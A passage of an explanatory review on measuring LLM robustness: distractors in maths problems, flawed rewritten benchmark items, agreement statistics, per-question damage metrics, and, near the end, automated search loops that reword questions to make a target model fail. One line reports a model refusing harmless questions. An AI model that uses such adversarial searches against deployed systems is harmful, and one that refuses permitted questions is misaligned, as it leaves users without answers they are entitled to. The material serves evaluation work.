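Asking a model whether a hint is true doesn't help much either. DeepSeek V3 labelled only 35.5% of the English hints as true when it saw them alone, yet it chose the hinted answer 77% of the time. On average, models changed their answers more often after hints they had labelled false or uncertain than after hints they had labelled true. This may be because models mostly label a hint "uncertain" when they know little about the subject. A fact-checking filter wouldn't help anyway, because every hint is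 true.

### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

Researchers have tested this kind of distraction longest in school mathematics. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) created GSM-IC by adding one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, so a year's supply costs $48. They added that Maria's neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the model answered $96. When prompted to break the problem into smaller questions, it stated that Maria buys soap every ten months and answered $960.

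Adding a sentence to each problem lowered the chain-of-thought accuracy of code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, from 95.0% to 72.4%. Shi and colleagues made many versions of each problem, and the model solved only 6% of the problems correctly in every version. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it wasn't. It was also lower when the sentence mentioned someone connected to a character in the problem, such as "Maria's neighbour", than when it mentioned a stranger (68.3% against 76.6%). The size of the number in the sentence made a smaller difference.

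In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) made the distractor look more relevant. Their GSM-NoOp problems include a clause that seems to affect the calculation but doesn't. A problem about counting apples, for instance, might include the detail that five were smaller than average, which can lead a model to subtract five. Adding one such clause lowered performance by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

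That conclusion went further than the evidence. It rested partly on a separate finding that accuracy drops when a problem's names and numbers change. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the original models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The altered problems also contained somewhat larger numbers, which accounted for the effect in half of those eight. The re-analysis did not cover the irrelevant clauses, so it gives no reason to doubt the GSM-NoOp result for the 2024 models.

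*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GSM-DC, the most carefully controlled test for 2025 models. A program creates a network of quantities that depend on one another and marks the path that leads to the answer. It then picks some quantities outside that path as distractors and writes everything out as a word problem. In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 supermarkets of one kind. The Science Park has one more market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has markets. The supermarkets on the Engineering Campus and the seafood shops, whose number is a sum of the others, are distractors. They look exactly like the relevant sentences, and the tester can add as many as needed without changing the answer.

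On problems that take five steps, Grok-3-Beta got every step right in 43% of cases with one distractor and 19% with fifteen. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. The loss was smaller on problems with fewer steps. Yang and colleagues describe the relation as a power law, with the error rate proportional to the number of distractors raised to some exponent. For Grok-3-Beta they give exponents of 0.11 for two steps and 0.49 for five. The percentages are a safer guide than these exponents, because an exponent of 0.49 would raise the five-step error rate from 57% with one distractor to an impossible 57 × 15^0.49 ≈ 215% with fifteen.

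These scores also understate how well the models would work for a user, because every equation in the written solution must be right and every step must use only quantities already defined. The problems also use arithmetic modulo 5, so the expected answer to the meat-market question is 1, the remainder when 16 is divided by 5. A model could understand the problem and still fail on form. GPT-4.1 scored only 26% with just one distractor. Final answers were correct much more often, although their accuracy also fell as the number of distractors grew.

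Irrelevant context can have little effect on newer models' average accuracy. *The Illusion of Robustness* tested OpenAI's gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.5 on questions with and without irrelevant context, at four levels of reasoning effort. Average accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, gpt-5.4 with reasoning switched off lost 2.1 points. Akimitsu found a much larger average loss, but the two studies used different models, questions and added text, so better models may not explain the whole difference.

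*Lost in the Noise* (2026) covers reasoning models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For most of them, the worst distractors were "hard negatives", passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer. Giving the models tools such as a search function made them more vulnerable, because they tended to treat distractors as reliable evidence and kept calling the tools for more. Many deployed systems now give models tools, so a good score from a model tested without them may be misleading.

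Worked examples in the prompt can also introduce distractors. Shi and colleagues found that an example containing an irrelevant sentence raised code-davinci-002's accuracy on problems with similar distractors from 72.4% to 76.8%, and made little difference on ordinary problems. But *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that adding irrelevant details to correct examples, such as the weight of some marbles in a problem about how many there are, could lower accuracy on plain questions, especially for smaller models and harder tasks. It seems best to choose examples that resemble the questions users will send, including any irrelevant details.

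### Length and competing information

The most direct test of whether these additions do harm simply by lengthening the prompt is in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), which compares GSM-NoOp's misleading clauses with filler of the same length. Filler without digits had no detectable effect on accuracy. Filler that repeated the number from the misleading clause in a purely descriptive role lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, and the misleading clauses themselves lowered it by roughly 10. A stray number therefore does some harm just by being there, and more when it seems to belong in the calculation.

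Islam and colleagues' results fit this. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini made no errors when it needed every rule in a chain of 128. Its accuracy fell to 80% when it needed only four rules and another 128 were irrelevant, even though the prompt was about as long and the argument much shorter. In the contract experiment, the number of extracts stayed the same, but replacing random extracts with similar ones still lowered GPT-5's score by almost 12 points. Shuffling adds no words, yet in CogLoadBench it reduced performance on maths more than adding 49 extra problems did.

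Length may still matter for weaker models or much longer prompts. In *Lost in the Noise*, random text alone caused a 64.2% drop for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. Adding more distractors also makes it more likely that one will resemble the target, so the effects of length and similarity are hard to separate in ordinary documents.

On this evidence, the most harmful changes are breaking the connection between facts and supplying a plausible wrong answer. Leaving out a name in a chain and mixing up the sentences of several problems each lowered accuracy by more than 30 points in at least one family of CogLoadBench, and a single true but misleading hint halved accuracy in TruthTrap. A secondary task or a moderate amount of unrelated text usually lowers accuracy by a few points at most. This ranking is rough, because no study has tried all of these changes on the same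 current models. A tester who adds distractors should also run a version with neutral, number-free filler of the same length. If accuracy drops only with the distractors, trimming the prompt to a set length won't fix the problem, and the tester needs to find which added sentences lead the model away from the right answer.

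## Checking that the altered question still has the same answer

A drop in accuracy is evidence of a weakness in the model only if the altered questions still have their original answers. Suppose a model answers every question in a set correctly, and rewording accidentally changes the correct answer to a tenth of them. If its responses are graded against the original answers, the model will seem to lose ten percentage points even if it answers every reworded question correctly.

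False alarms like this are common. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes automated tests that alter an input in a known way and flag a failure when the model's output doesn't change, or stay the same, as expected. A manual check of 967 apparent failures found that 62% were real and that the most common cause of false alarms was a faulty alteration. *LLMORPH* (2026), a follow-up, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the alteration and the task.

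Nobody outside the original teams appears to have published a recheck of the items in ObfusQA or LogiQAte, but both papers print enough examples for readers to check some items themselves.

### Flawed examples in ObfusQA

One altered version of the base question "What is the capital of Australia?" adds distractors and asks whether "the principal federal city" is more populous than a city known for its horse racing, or rivals "the harbour city". The reference answer is still Canberra, but the question is now about population. A sensible reply would be that Canberra is much smaller than Melbourne or Sydney, yet a model gets credit only if it ignores the comparison.

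Another base question is who wrote the novel *Gentlemen Prefer Blondes*. The answer is Anita Loos, but the overloaded version calls Loos the author's "contemporary", which implies that someone else wrote the book. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered Edith Wharton and GPT-4o answered Evelyn Waugh. Both are wrong, but the wording gave the models good reason to rule out Loos.

The overloaded version of a question about the world's smallest country describes a state smaller than the gardens of the "pontifical enclave". That enclave is Vatican City, which is also the reference answer, but a country can't be smaller than its own gardens. GPT-4o answered Vatican City anyway, so this flaw probably raised its score.

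Some of these errors occur because Ghosh and colleagues told Gemini to put incorrect facts in the overloaded versions. An incorrect fact can be harmless if it is separate from the question. For example, one question about photosynthesis mentions that scientists once mistakenly believed soil was a plant's main food, which doesn't change the answer. But when the incorrect fact is part of the description that identifies the answer, the description may fit nobody, or somebody else.

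### Flawed examples in LogiQAte

Borah and colleagues use "Humans are mammals" to illustrate a correct rewrite. The new version amounts to "It is false that, if something is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal". In logical notation, this is

¬(∃x ¬Animal(x) → ∃x (Human(x) ∧ ¬Mammal(x))).

An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The rewrite is therefore equivalent to

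∃x ¬Animal(x) ∧ ∀x (Human(x) → Mammal(x)),

or "something is not an animal, and all humans are mammals". The original contains only the second half. In a world with one inhabitant, a human who is both a mammal and an animal, the original would be true and the rewrite false.

The extra claim is harmless in most puzzles. Any conclusion that followed from the original still follows from the stronger rewrite. But a conclusion such as "not everything is an animal" follows only from the rewrite, so the correct answer could change from false to true.

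Borah and colleagues also print one success and one failure by GPT-5 for each of the four tasks. Three of the four failures seem to result from flawed questions.

- In the logic example, any game that sells more than a million copies makes a Top 10 list, and *The Legend of Zelda* has sold more than a million. It follows that *Zelda* is on the list. The rewrite makes such sales "a necessity" for being on the list, which reverses the rule, since a game could then sell two million copies and still be left off. GPT-5 pointed this out and answered "false". Borah and colleagues blame the model for reversing the implication, but the rewrite had already reversed it. (Another rewritten premise contradicts itself if read strictly, so the item may have no sensible answer.)
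- In the family example, V points to a boy and calls him the son of the only son of V's grandfather, which makes him V's brother. The rewrite replaces "grandfather" with "great-grandfather's only grandson", a phrase that the replacement list gives for "father". The boy is now the son of the only son of V's father. If V is male, that only son is V, and the boy is V's son, as GPT-5 answered. If V is female, the boy is her nephew. He can't be her brother, but "brother" is still the reference answer.
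- In the directions example, Shahid and Rohit set off in opposite directions. After each kilometre, one turns left and the other turns right, so they meet after 3 km. The rewrite, as printed, leaves out the opposite directions. GPT-5 assumed that both men started north and correctly worked out that they would meet again after 4 km.

GPT-5 made a genuine mistake on the number-series question. It worked out that the missing term was 31 but answered 141, the term that would come after the end of the series.

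A correct answer doesn't prove that a rewrite is sound either. In the original version of the logic example that GPT-5 got right, Diamond Mine is a wrestling group formed in WWE, an American wrestling company. The rewrite, read strictly, contradicts this, but the expected answer happens to be "false" for both versions.

The family puzzles have a wider problem, because several phrases on the replacement list are ambiguous. "Grandfather's only son" is supposed to mean the father, but if the grandfather is the mother's father, his only son is an uncle. In the puzzle where D is the wife of C, and C is F's grandfather's only son, D could be F's aunt by marriage rather than F's mother. Similarly, "sister-in-law's husband" is supposed to mean a brother, but a sister-in-law can be a spouse's sister, whose husband is usually not a brother. The list also replaces both "son" and "nephew" with "father's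 grandson", so a reader can't tell which one the original puzzle used. Other facts in a puzzle may make the meaning clear, so a puzzle that contains one of these phrases can still have the same answer.

The coded number series are fair only if the solver knows the code. A solver might guess that planets stand for their order from the Sun, but couldn't read a digit off an MD5 string by eye. The printed prompts include the keys for planets and hashes, so those two can be solved. There is no such prompt for the third kind, which adds up character codes, so it's unclear what the models saw.

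The paper's examples of the codes contain mistakes. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 appears as Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, which decodes to 2, 4, 5, 6 under the key, a series with no obvious next term. The character codes of "Venus" add up to 529, but the paper gives 541. A script produced the dataset items, so they may not contain these mistakes.

### Human review and Cohen's kappa

Both teams tried to catch such errors. When two of ObfusQA's annotators disagreed, a third reviewer decided. Borah and colleagues had two computer science students check every pair of questions, and for the logic task they also used Prover9, a program that searches for logical proofs. It can confirm that two formulas are equivalent by deriving each from the other. However, Prover9 checks only the formulas, so the English sentence written to match a correct formula can still mean something else.

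Both papers also report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share expected if each gave out labels at their usual rate but at random. Suppose two annotators each approve 90% of the items and agree on 97.5% of them. Chance agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.975 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ 0.86.

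ObfusQA has a high kappa of 0.862. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as 86.2% agreement, but the actual rate could be much higher, as the example shows. LogiQAte's kappas are also high, at 0.89 for the reworded logic premises, 0.90 for the family puzzles and 0.88 for the directions. LogiQAte reports no kappa for the number series.

But kappa measures only how much the annotators agree with each other, and they can agree and both be wrong. ObfusQA's annotators compared each version with its base question, and somebody who has just read "What is the capital of Australia?" can easily take the question about population to mean the same thing. LogiQAte's guidelines presented the mammals rewrite as equivalent and "grandfather's only son" as the father, so annotators who followed them would make the same mistakes and still agree.

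Kappa can also be low when almost every item passes, because chance agreement is then already close to 100% and a few disagreements can bring kappa down to zero. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) describes an audit of 690 factual questions in which two people agreed 99.3% of the time on whether the reference answer was correct, yet kappa was about zero. In *BenchBench* (2026), two raters agreed on 97.3% of judgements about fatal flaws, but a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.32. A tester should therefore report the raw agreement and the number of rejected items as well as kappa.

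### How many items are flawed

The printed examples show that both benchmarks contain flawed items, but they can't show how many. The examples are not a random sample, and flawed items are especially likely to appear among a model's failures.

Flawed rewrites would have to be very common to explain the largest drops in accuracy on their own. On the logic task, GPT-5 fell from 98% to 56%. Suppose it handled the reworded premises as well as the plain ones, and a share f of the rewrites had the wrong label. Its score would then be 98(1 − f) + 2f, which equals 56 only if f is about 44%. That share seems too high, though a smaller one could still account for much of the drop.

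Other benchmarks suggest that the share of rewritten questions that keep their meaning depends on how heavy the rewriting is and which model does it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested light changes such as typos and split words, and a model acting as judge flagged only five of 2,400 as damaging the question. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) manually checked 50 full paraphrases from each of three models, and the meaning was preserved in 96% of GPT-OSS 20B's, 78% of Qwen3 4B's and 62% of Gemma 3 27B's. ObfusQA and LogiQAte rewrite their questions more heavily than either benchmark.

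Base questions can be faulty too. Most of ObfusQA's questions come from TriviaQA, and only 123 of the 169 TriviaQA items that Dutta and colleagues audited passed. Their audit was strict and also rejected items that were ambiguous or had answers that change over time.

Two people scored up to 99% on LogiQAte items, which is the best evidence that most of the items are sound. The evidence would be stronger if it were clear that they had not seen the plain versions first, since nobody could get "brother" from the wording of V's puzzle. ObfusQA has no human score.

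### Exact match and longer answers

Exact-match scoring can mark a right answer wrong even if the question is sound. Under ObfusQA's rule, "Michelangelo Buonarroti" is marked wrong if the reference list contains only "Michelangelo". This problem is worse for obfuscated questions if they lead models to give longer answers. For example, one overloaded question about the largest planet ends by asking whether that planet is mostly solid rock. The complete answer "Jupiter, and no" would be marked wrong.

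It's also unclear how strictly Ghosh and colleagues applied the rule. They include "Moon, that white thing" in a set of answers they say were mostly scored correct, although it should fail for the same reason as "Pope, and his relative".

In LogiQAte, the reference answer to one direction puzzle is "5.83 km away, North-East". A point 3 km east and 5 km north lies about 31° east of north, which is closer to north-north-east than to north-east, so a more precise answer would be marked wrong. Strict scoring like this may partly explain why GPT-4o got only 29% right even on the plain direction puzzles.

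A tester can reduce scoring errors by fixing the answer format in the prompt and listing acceptable alternative answers. A person or another model can then judge the answers that fail exact match, without knowing which version of the question they came from. If the accuracy gap between plain and obfuscated questions shrinks, part of the original gap came from the scoring.

### A checking procedure

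Before anyone rewords the question, the tester should write down what it asks, every acceptable answer, and any assumption it depends on, such as "grandfather" meaning the father's father. Romanou and colleagues accept a change if it preserves the expected answer and all the information needed to reach it. With heavier rewording, every clue must also be true of the right answer, and no other answer may fit all the clues.

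At least two people should then solve the altered question without seeing the base question or the reference answer. They can look up facts, because the check tests the wording, not their memory. Each person writes down an answer and any other reasonable reading of the question. Mixing in some deliberately bad rewrites, as Romanou and colleagues did, helps show whether the annotators notice them. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark about industrial machines, includes a blind check in which the answers to 19 of 20 items matched the stored ones.

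A model can't replace human checkers, because it may recall the answer to the original question instead of working from the altered one. According to *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (2025), models can solve programming and mathematics tasks too garbled for a person to read, even with key instructions missing. They could not do this with tasks published after their training data ended, so they were probably remembering the originals.

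Programs can check some items more thoroughly than people can. A script can add up the steps of a route, decode a number series or try every small family tree that fits a puzzle. For logic problems, someone who hasn't seen the original formula should translate the English back into logic, and a theorem prover can then try to derive each formula from the other.

Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, 2026) checked rewritten programming problems by running a trusted solution on the examples in each rewrite. They also required a model that had no part in the rewriting to solve each rewritten problem. Human annotators still found that 20 of 480 sampled rewrites had changed the task or introduced an error, so people should read a sample even after automatic checks.

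The last step is to discard or relabel the altered questions that failed the check. One with a single clear new answer can stay in the test as a separate question, but both it and its base question should be left out of the before-and-after comparison. A question with no answer can be used to test abstention, and one with several answers belongs with the ambiguous questions. The tester should make these decisions before seeing any model's results, as Dutta and colleagues did. Checking only the questions that a model got wrong would remove only the flaws that lowered its score.

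## Measuring the damage question by question

Once the altered questions have passed these checks, the obvious next step is to compare average accuracy on the plain and altered versions. That comparison can miss most of the damage, because prediction flips in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a tester asks a model ten questions, twenty times each, and then asks them all again with some irrelevant text in front:

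| Question | Correct without the text | Correct with the text | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | −80 |
| 2 | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 | −30 |
| 3 | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 | +10 |
| 4 | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 | +40 |
| 5 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 | +60 |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| 9 and 10 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 |

The model gives 116 correct answers out of 200 both times, so its accuracy stays at 58%. Gains on questions 4 and 5 offset losses on others, but they don't help people who ask question 1, who used to get the right answer every time and now get a wrong one four times out of five.

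### Instability and Worst-tail Degradation

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang) proposes two measures in which gains on some questions don't cancel out losses on others. Both start from Δᵢ, the accuracy on question i with the added text minus the accuracy without it.

Instability is the average size of these changes, ignoring their sign:

Instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N.

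In the example, this is (80 + 30 + 10 + 40 + 60) / 10 = 22 points. Worst-tail Degradation is the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. The example has only ten questions, so its Worst-tail Degradation is the 80 points lost on question 1.

Instability measures how much the added text affects a model's answers, but a model whose answers mostly improve can have the same Instability as one whose answers mostly get worse. Worst-tail Degradation measures only harm, on the questions affected worst.

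### The pseudo-word experiment

To test models with text that could not plausibly matter, Zhang and colleagues made up 10,000 pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa". They removed any too close to real English words and strung the rest into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. They put each text before the question as a separate message.

The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; GPQA, which covers graduate-level science; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions; and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. GPQA supplied 190 questions, and the others supplied 500 each. Eight models answered every question 20 times without pseudo-words and 20 times with them, twice for each of the ten texts.

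Δᵢ averages over all ten texts, so a text that helps with a question can cancel out one that hurts. Instability may therefore understate how much any single text matters.

One arithmetic question shows how a loss can happen. GPT-5.4 had to work out 22 / 2 + 9 and choose from ten options. Without the pseudo-words, it first chose 19, then calculated in its explanation that 11 + 9 = 20 and corrected itself. With them, it also first chose 19, but then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept the wrong answer. GPT-5.4 did better with the pseudo-words on another question, which asked which vowel has no vertical axis of symmetry. It correctly chose E with them, but without them it chose Z, which isn't a vowel.

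### Correcting for chance

Both measures come out above zero even when the added text does nothing. If a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy on two batches of 20 answers will differ by about 12.5 percentage points on average by chance. Picking out the worst tenth of questions inflates the result further, because it favours questions where chance produced the largest drops.

Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor from the answers without pseudo-words. For each question, a program draws 20 of those answers at random, with replacement, as a simulated baseline, and two more for each of the ten texts as simulated answers with pseudo-words. Both groups come from the same pool, so any difference between them is due to chance. The program calculates both measures from these simulated results, repeats the process 1,000 times and averages each measure. Zhang and colleagues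 then subtract these averages from the real results.

The correction roughly halves GPT-5.5's measured loss on MMLU-Pro. Its raw Worst-tail Degradation was 20.6 points, but the noise floor, which is the loss due to chance, was 10.6, leaving 10.0.

Subtraction is a rough method, because real effects and luck don't simply add together. As a check, Zhang and colleagues used half of the answers to find the worst-affected tenth of questions and the other half to measure the loss on them, so that bad luck in the first half could not inflate the result. This gave a larger loss than subtraction for 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. For example, GPT-5.5's loss on MMLU-Pro was 12.0 points by this method and 10.0 by subtraction. The losses calculated by subtraction are therefore probably a little too low.

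### Steady averages, large losses

The table shows the results on MMLU-Pro, with Instability and Worst-tail Degradation corrected for chance. Accuracy is in per cent and the other columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without pseudo-words | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
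| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Five of the eight averages changed by less than a point. GPT-4.1's average did not change, but its 50 worst-affected questions lost almost 20 points each. A loss of that size on a tenth of the questions lowers the average by about two points, so gains on other questions must have offset it. Most questions hardly changed, and the most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth together accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

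GPT-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models that ran without reasoning. Its average changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, but its Worst-tail Degradation ranged from 4.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam to 12.2 on GPQA. Mistral Large 3 had the largest Worst-tail Degradation, at 53.2 points on GPQA. It also had a Worst-tail Degradation of 51.6 points on SimpleQA, although its average there fell by only 1.8.

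Figures can also be low because the model had few correct answers to lose. GPT-5.5 answered only 12.9% of Humanity's Last Exam correctly without pseudo-words, which probably helps explain the figure of 4.3. Reports should therefore give the baseline accuracy next to both measures.

Average accuracy sometimes shifts too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on GPQA. All eight models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Longer reasoning reduces the losses but does not eliminate them.

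A more accurate model can have a higher Worst-tail Degradation. In a separate test on MMLU with shorter texts, the base version of Gemma 4 12B scored 58.5% and had a Worst-tail Degradation of 24.5 points. The version that Google trained further to follow instructions scored 78.5% but had a Worst-tail Degradation of 40.7 points. Part of this difference may be because a model that gets more questions right can lose more points.

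### Which questions change

The affected questions differ from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' per-question changes was 0.00. When Zhang and colleagues split one model's answers in half, the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73, so chance variation in the answers can't explain the lack of correlation between models.

They also compared the models' lists of most degraded questions using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. Two random lists of 50 from 500 questions would share about five, for an index of 5/95 ≈ 0.05. The models' lists averaged 0.09, or about eight shared questions.

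A tester therefore can't assume that questions fragile for one model are also fragile for another. The same goes for a new version of a model, since the changes in the two versions of Gemma 4 12B had a correlation of 0.01.

The changes follow more of a pattern within a single model. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4's changes had an average correlation of 0.37 across four kinds of irrelevant text, including web pages and earlier questions with their answers. Accuracy is also more likely to change on questions that a model already answers inconsistently, though it may rise or fall. The correlation between inconsistency and change was initially 0.66, but fell to 0.21 when Zhang and colleagues measured the two on separate answers. Using the same answers for both had inflated the correlation, because chance variation in those answers affected both measurements.

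Even ten tokens of pseudo-words (three or four pseudo-words, or about 21 characters) had an effect. More text generally did more harm, although GPT-5.5's Worst-tail Degradation levelled off after 100 tokens while GPT-5.4's kept rising up to 10,000. The length also affected which questions changed. For GPT-5.4, the changes at 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those at 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those at 10,000. A test with a short text will therefore show that a model is unstable, but not which questions would fail in a long prompt.

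### Paraphrases

Ordinary rewording also produces changes that cancel out in the average. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the questions, and automatic checks removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. The study then compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across the different wordings. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but on one benchmark the result changed for as many as 23% of the questions.

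That 23% comes from Qwen3 1.7B, a small model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 16.9% by both methods. The published rates imply that it answered 65 of the 385 original questions correctly and that the comparison across wordings turned 22 of those right answers wrong and 22 wrong answers right. These 44 questions make up about half of the 23%. The rest switched between a wrong answer and no answer, which may matter to a user but doesn't affect accuracy.

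Faghih and colleagues also counted how often a model answered every wording of a question correctly. By this measure, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 94% to 70%. Some of that drop probably comes from faulty paraphrases, since several models answered about 95% of the original problems correctly but none got more than 74.2% right in every wording.

The human checks are consistent with this. People disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of the GSM8K paraphrases they reviewed. If half of those were faulty, and faults were spread evenly over sets of about 8.4 paraphrases, then 1 − 0.962^8.4 ≈ 28% of the sets would contain at least one faulty paraphrase. A measure that requires a correct answer to every wording is very sensitive to such faults. Comparison with the most common result is less sensitive, and by that measure GPT-4.1's result changed for only 3.1% of the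 problems, or 2.0% with a stricter check on the paraphrases.

The models in this study always gave their most likely answer, which removes sampling randomness. However, if a model is almost evenly split between two answers, a tiny change in wording can flip its answer, which looks the same as a large effect. Repeated sampling would show that the original answer's share had only fallen from, say, 52% to 48%.

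### When the average falls too

Changes don't always cancel out. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a language model's own output or confidence determines whether and when to search a collection of documents before answering. Spelling errors lowered the accuracy of one such system, built on QwQ-32B, from 63.4% to 50.6% on questions that require several facts. The errors were heavy, as in "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri", so everyday typos would probably cause a smaller drop.

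Twelve volunteers also wrote two new versions of each of 600 questions. These rewrites changed the model's decision about whether to search in up to 55% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the rate was still 44.6% when the model always gave its most likely output, so random sampling wasn't the main reason.

A system that searches several times has more chances to go wrong, and an early mistake can affect every later step. In one example, the question was which of two films had the director born earlier. The first two searches were almost the same for the original question and a volunteer's rewrite of it. By the fourth search, the system was looking up a director's birth year for the original question, but a Korean film director for the rewrite. For the rewrite, neither search after the second found a useful document.

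This example also shows why rewrites by people need checking. The volunteer's version began "Who was born first director of", which seems to call for a person as the answer, but the answer to the original question is a film. Some of the accuracy loss on human rewrites may come from changes in meaning like this.

### Requiring every answer to be right

Worst-tail Degradation measures an alteration's effect, but some users mainly need to know what share of questions a model answers correctly every time. Kelly and colleagues measured this share in *Humanity's First Exam*, where the five best models averaged 86%.

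The researchers collected six answers to each question and calculated the chance that four of them, picked at random, would all be right. If all six are right, the chance is 100%. If five are right, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the wrong answer, so the chance is 33%. The score for a group of four variants is the product of their chances, so one wrong answer out of 24 cuts it from 100% to 33%.

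Such a strict measure makes small differences look large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) but 29.4 points behind on consistency (63.0% against 92.4%). Refusals to answer harmless questions accounted for 4.4 of those points.

Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Asking again can reveal only the second kind of error.

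Different models tended to fail the same questions in this test, whereas the changes in the pseudo-word experiment did not show this overlap. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The two results are compatible because Kelly and colleagues counted all errors, while Zhang and colleagues subtracted each model's usual accuracy. A hard question is likely to be hard for many models, especially since Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had failed. Subtracting usual accuracy removes this shared difficulty and leaves only the effect of the added text.

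### What to report

A report on how much an alteration harms a model should include five things.

- Paired results. Each altered question needs its own base question, with the same model version, settings and scoring for both. The report should give both accuracies as well as the difference.
- Repeated samples. Twenty answers to each version of 500 questions means 20,000 answers per model, which may cost too much. Fewer answers mean more noise, however. With five per version, luck alone moves a question that the model gets right half the time by about 25 points on average.
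- Flips in both directions. "22 lost and 22 gained" is much more informative than "no change". Refusals and missing answers should have their own count.
- The tail. Alongside the average loss on the worst-affected tenth, the report should give the number of questions in that tenth and a margin of error. A tenth of GPQA's 190 questions is only 19. It is best to pick these questions using half of the answers and measure the loss on the other half.
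- An unaltered control. The tester runs the base questions a second time and treats this run as if it were the altered version. Any Instability or Worst-tail Degradation that appears is noise, and an alteration has to exceed it before it counts as harmful.

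## Searching automatically for wordings that cause errors

Sampling ordinary rewordings shows how often they cause errors. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), for example, uses a model to paraphrase each benchmark question five times, without trying to find the most harmful version. But an attacker needs only one wording that causes an error. To find out whether one exists, a tester has to search for it, using the tested model's answers to decide what to try next.

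A successful search can prove that a wording that causes errors exists, provided the rewording hasn't changed the correct answer and the error isn't due to chance. It doesn't show how often users would write something similar. A failed search is only weak evidence that no such wording exists, because a longer search might have found one.

### The search loop

*SECA* (2025) treats the task as an optimisation problem. The goal is to find the prompt most likely to cause a wrong answer among those that read naturally and stay close in meaning to the original. Most search programs use a similar loop. One model proposes a rewrite, a checker tests whether the meaning is the same, and the target model answers. The program then scores the result and uses the score to guide the next rewrite.

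Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, built a simple version of this search that rewords maths problems. Qwen2.5-32B rewords each problem and judges whether the new wording keeps the original meaning and leads to a wrong answer. It then uses that verdict in its next attempt. Five of these conversations run in parallel for up to three rounds, and all stop at the first success.

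With this limit of 15 rewrites, Llama 3 8B failed on 64% of 300 grade-school problems that it had answered correctly in their original form. With a limit of 50, it failed on 88%.

### A search guided by distances

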